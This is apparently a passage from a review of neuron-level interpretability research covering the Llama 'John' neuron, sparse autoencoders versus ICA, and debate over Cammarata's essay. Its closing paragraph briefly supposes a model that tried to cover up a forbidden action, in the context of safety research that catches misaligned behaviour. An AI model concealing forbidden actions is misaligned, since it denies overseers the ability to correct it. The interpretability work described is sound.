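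Shone and Dunlap concentrate on a neuron's output. Their "John" neuron is number 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If its activation is −3 on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and −2 on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, it adds −3w and −2w respectively, where w is its output vector. Both point in the direction of −w, which is toward "John", so both raise that word's score. Someone who looked only at the prompts would call the neuron polysemantic because their subjects are unrelated, but judged by its output, it has one function.

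A neuron's output vector is fixed, so it can contribute two unrelated concepts only if that vector combines them, for instance by raising both "John" and "volcano". Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. They found two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The 1% is probably somewhat too low, because the count could miss mixtures that the J-lens can't translate into words, such as those in early layers. Avrahamy and colleagues also split neurons' output vectors into several groups of words each, which is hard to reconcile with the 1% unless most of those groups are related.

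You also can't tell from the neuron's clean output when it will fire. A security team that used this neuron to detect mentions of the password cracker would get false alarms from discussions of the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether each layer has its own code by taking the vector a neuron adds in one layer and adding it in another. If so, the moved vector should lose its meaning or acquire a new one. They found that it keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes sense because every layer adds to the same residual stream. This also makes output vectors from different layers comparable, which an agent needs when it searches a whole model for neurons on one subject.

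For factual recall, the results largely confirm the old observation. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it, much as with the Texas and capital-city neurons that contributed to the answer "Austin".

But editing a fact is still difficult. Making a model forget John the Ripper would require changing many neurons, and some of them, like the "John" neuron, are also used to recall other facts that the model should keep.

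### Sparse autoencoders and ICA as alternatives

The main attraction of an SAE is that it can have more features than the layer has neurons. If a small network distinguishes taxis from vans only through a combination of neurons, an SAE can give each its own feature. But SAEs lose accuracy. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the best SAE reconstructions of the time usually left the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

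By that standard, zeroing 92% of the expert activations in every layer does surprisingly little harm. The comparison is rough because the SAE had to reconstruct the whole residual stream, while the ablation left attention and the shared expert intact. SAEs have also improved since 2024, which makes the comparison less current. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are about as sparse a basis as SAE features for grammar circuits.

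Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, is an alternative that takes less compute. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies it to language models. The tool first rescales every activation vector to the same length. It then centres the data and whitens it, stretching the space until all directions vary equally and none are correlated. Finally, it searches for the directions along which the values look least like a bell curve. Adding up many unrelated influences tends to produce a bell curve, whereas a direction that tracks one subject is near zero most of the time and occasionally large. ROTATE uses kurtosis for the same reason. Like a neuron, each ICA direction has a positive and a negative side.

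Liu and Han compared SAEs and ICA on GPT-2 using a sentence about a bank. The SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span, while the ICA directions varied more smoothly across related words such as "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash". One ICA direction, for conditional repetition, matches an SAE feature with a cosine similarity of 0.75, but many others have only moderate or weak matches.

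ICA was competitive with public SAEs on a standard benchmark that trains probes on a handful of features, despite having far fewer directions. Removing a few ICA directions affected the intended classification and had comparatively little effect on others. Removing 500 caused broad disruption because 500 was a large share of all the ICA directions.

ICA can't find more directions than the activations have dimensions, so it must miss some features if superposition is common. It is still a useful comparison because it finds readable directions that aren't neurons, which shows that readability can't be what makes neurons special. A better argument for studying neurons is that each one is a step in the model's actual computation, since the model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately and adds the neuron's output to the residual stream.

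*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared explanations built from neurons with those built from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder to interpret. This result may not carry over to current language models, because AlexNet is much older and Cammarata's retraining experiment suggests that architecture makes a big difference. The comparison would be worth repeating on Qwen or Llama.

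### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. *Media Monitor* (2026), an earlier summary of the *MIT Technology Review* report, mentions one researcher who called the essay a major moment in scientific history. The critics it names were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

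The word "hunch" was fairer in October, when Potts was responding to an informal essay, than it is now that the two November studies have tested parts of that essay with interventions. His other complaint still has force, because the hard problems involve more than reading single neurons.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Hilton's figure is about the whole computation while Cammarata's is about parts considered singly. Hilton's also looks more like a judgement than a measurement. Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs in which one neuron is in an earlier layer and could influence the other. Someone with an accurate sentence about every neuron would still know very little about which of those pairs matter for a given answer, and nothing about attention, which determines what information reaches each token. Cammarata concedes in the interview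 that some people have taken his claims too far, that he isn't offering a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Transluce described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but those descriptions alone didn't explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The explanation also required attribution, grouping and ablation, though the descriptions made it much easier to assemble.

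Prediction is the hardest standard, and nobody has tested neurons against it properly. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predict when a neuron will fire, which is very different from predicting what the model will write. A good standard would be the one testingthewaters proposed, that an explanation should give us more information than the prompt does. Their list of unusual texts includes gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely. They also point out that we can't tell whether the methods would work on commercial models whose architectures are secret.

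An agent could test in an afternoon whether neuron descriptions help predict a model's behavior. It would collect a few hundred unusual prompts and ask judge models to predict how an open-weight model will respond to each. One judge would see only the prompt, a second would also see descriptions of the neurons most active on it, and a third would see the prompt with descriptions taken from a different prompt. If the second judge predicted best, the descriptions would have added useful information. The third judge is needed as a control because any extra text might make a judge more careful or more confident.

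Much of this dispute stems from the goal of understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this had historically been the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour as it happens and finding its cause. It also studies models at several levels of abstraction. An investigator who needs to know why a model tried to cover up a forbidden action can use a neuron, an SAE feature or a probe, whichever gives an answer that holds up when tested.
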